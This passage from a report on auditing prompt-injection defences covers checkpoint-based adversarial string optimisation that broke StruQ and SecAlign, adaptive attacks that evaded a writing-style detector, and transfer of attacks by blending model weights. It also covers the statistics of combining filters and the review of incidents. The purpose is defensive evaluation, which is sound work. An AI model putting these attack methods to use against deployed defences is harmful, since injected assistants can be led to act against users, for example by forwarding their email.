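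They also suggest testing new attacks on models that the tester has broken on purpose. The email company could make a copy of its detector that ignores the last 100 tokens of every email. If the search cannot find a flaw that large, its failure against the real detector is little evidence that the detector is secure.

The next step is to compare each successful attack with the written statement. An attack from the right-hand column doesn't contradict the company's claims, although the company may want another defence against it. An attack that fits every row of the middle column counts against the claims. It may also depend on a property that the statement doesn't mention, such as the email's formatting.

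### Giving testers more access than attackers

A developer cannot know what attacks people will invent next year. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, propose to make up for this by giving testers more access than any real attacker would have. (These are not the Yang and colleagues who built MrGuard.)

Developers who train a model to resist injections can save intermediate versions (checkpoints), and the early ones are still easy to attack. The auditor optimises an adversarial string against an early checkpoint, uses that string as the starting point for attacking a later one, and repeats this until reaching the finished model. Each step is small because neighbouring checkpoints are similar. Direct attacks on the StruQ and SecAlign defences had almost always failed. With this method, the success rate of the optimiser GCG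 rose to as much as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Another optimiser's success rate rose from 0% to 80% in one comparison.

If a defence survives such an audit, weaker attackers will probably fail too, which is why cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the system. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may depend on access that nobody outside the company has. Yang and colleagues therefore tested more realistic attackers. Strings that they optimised on one model also worked on a separately released model with a related defence. An attacker without the checkpoints could approximate them by blending the weights of the original and defended models. Nasr and colleagues later broke Meta SecAlign without any checkpoints.

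Yang and colleagues audited models trained to resist injections, not detectors. But the developer of a trained detector has the same materials, including its checkpoints and gradients, so the method should be easy to try there. Much of the audit also used only one instruction, which was to print a single word, although a second dataset provided more variety.

An adaptive test can also give the attacker too little access. Munirathinam describes an attack that reduced the writing-style detector's catch rate from 100% to zero. The full prompt-shield library still caught all 20 texts. But the attacker had adapted only to the one detector, so the test shows that fooling it does not automatically fool the others. An attacker who knew about the whole library, as in the library's own threat model, might do much better.

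### The false alarms of several filters

A company that finds gaps in its detector may add a filter for each one. Suppose it ends up with five, each of which flags 1% of harmless emails. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless emails that at least one filter flags is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

For an assistant that screens 200 harmless emails a day, false alarms rise from two a day to about ten. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the company would have to tune each filter to flag only about 0.2% of harmless emails, and each would then catch fewer attacks. The filters' errors may not be independent, in which case the combined rate could range from 1%, if all five flagged the same emails, to 5%, if they never overlapped.

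Independence matters much more for missed attacks. Five general-purpose detectors that each missed 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.03% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same attacks. A developer who multiplies the separate miss rates can underestimate the combined rate by a factor of several hundred, so the only safe course is to test the detectors together.

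Measuring how much a defence worsens answers for ordinary users takes similar care. The original evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign compared the models' answers with those of an unrelated model. The defended models beat it about as often as the undefended ones did, which suggested that the training had not made the answers worse. Jia and colleagues instead compared each defended model with the undefended model it came from. A judge preferred StruQ's answers 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, where equal quality would give about 50%. Scores on tasks with known answers also fell. On one benchmark, they dropped from 0.65 to 0.54 for StruQ and 0.48 for SecAlign.

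Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting security and usefulness together, because if one defence catches more attacks and another interferes less with ordinary use, neither is simply better. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, likewise recommends publishing false-positive rates on harmless prompts. It adds that developers should report on each way they offer a model, since the same model's safeguards may differ between platforms.

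### Assumptions nobody has listed

A list of assumptions can include only those that somebody has noticed. A careful developer in 2023 would probably have written down that attacks look like gibberish and sit at the end of the prompt, because those features were easy to see. Anyone would have been much less likely to write down that an injection triggers again when the assistant is rerun without the user's request. MELON depends on this assumption, and people learned that it could fail only after attacks on MELON.

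Theoretical results suggest that no list could be complete. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt can bring out that behaviour. They still consider testing worthwhile because it can block many attacks and make attacking take more effort than most attackers will spend. But they advise organisations facing serious harm to consider measures other than testing.

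The written statement still helps developers recognise assumptions it doesn't list. If an attack fits the assumption in every row and the defence still fails, the developer can see that a row must be missing, rather than treating the failure as just one more successful attack.

Open-ended testing by people can produce such surprises. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs, because many successful attacks use social tricks or long conversations that are hard to turn into a score for an optimiser. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran later that year gave this some support. Language models have become much stronger attackers since, so people's advantage may have shrunk. People also follow incentives, so a contest that rewards short attacks, as that one did, will reveal little about long ones.

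Testers who have read the statement may also look only at the assumptions it lists, so it seems sensible to withhold it from some of them. If two teams work separately, their results can be used to estimate roughly how many unstated assumptions remain to be found, by the method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 12 unstated assumptions and the other finds ten, with six in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, and since the teams found 16 between them, about four remain. The estimate is too low if some assumptions are hard for everyone to notice, which is likely when the testers have similar training.

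Reviewing real incidents is the other partial answer. For every attack that gets through in use, the company can identify the row whose assumption it violated, or add a new row and repeat the tests. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks keep appearing, and GovAI wants developers to report how they update their judgement when new findings emerge. Neither describes a row-by-row review, which is part of this report's own synthesis.

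Incident review works only for attacks that somebody notices. A successful injection has already got past the detector, and a user may never find out that the assistant forwarded an email. The company could inspect a random sample of unflagged emails, but even if a sample of 300 contained no injections, up to 1% of unflagged emails could still contain one, or about two a day for this assistant. Reviewing the assistant's actions is more promising, because there are fewer of them and a forwarded email leaves a record however the attacker worded the request.
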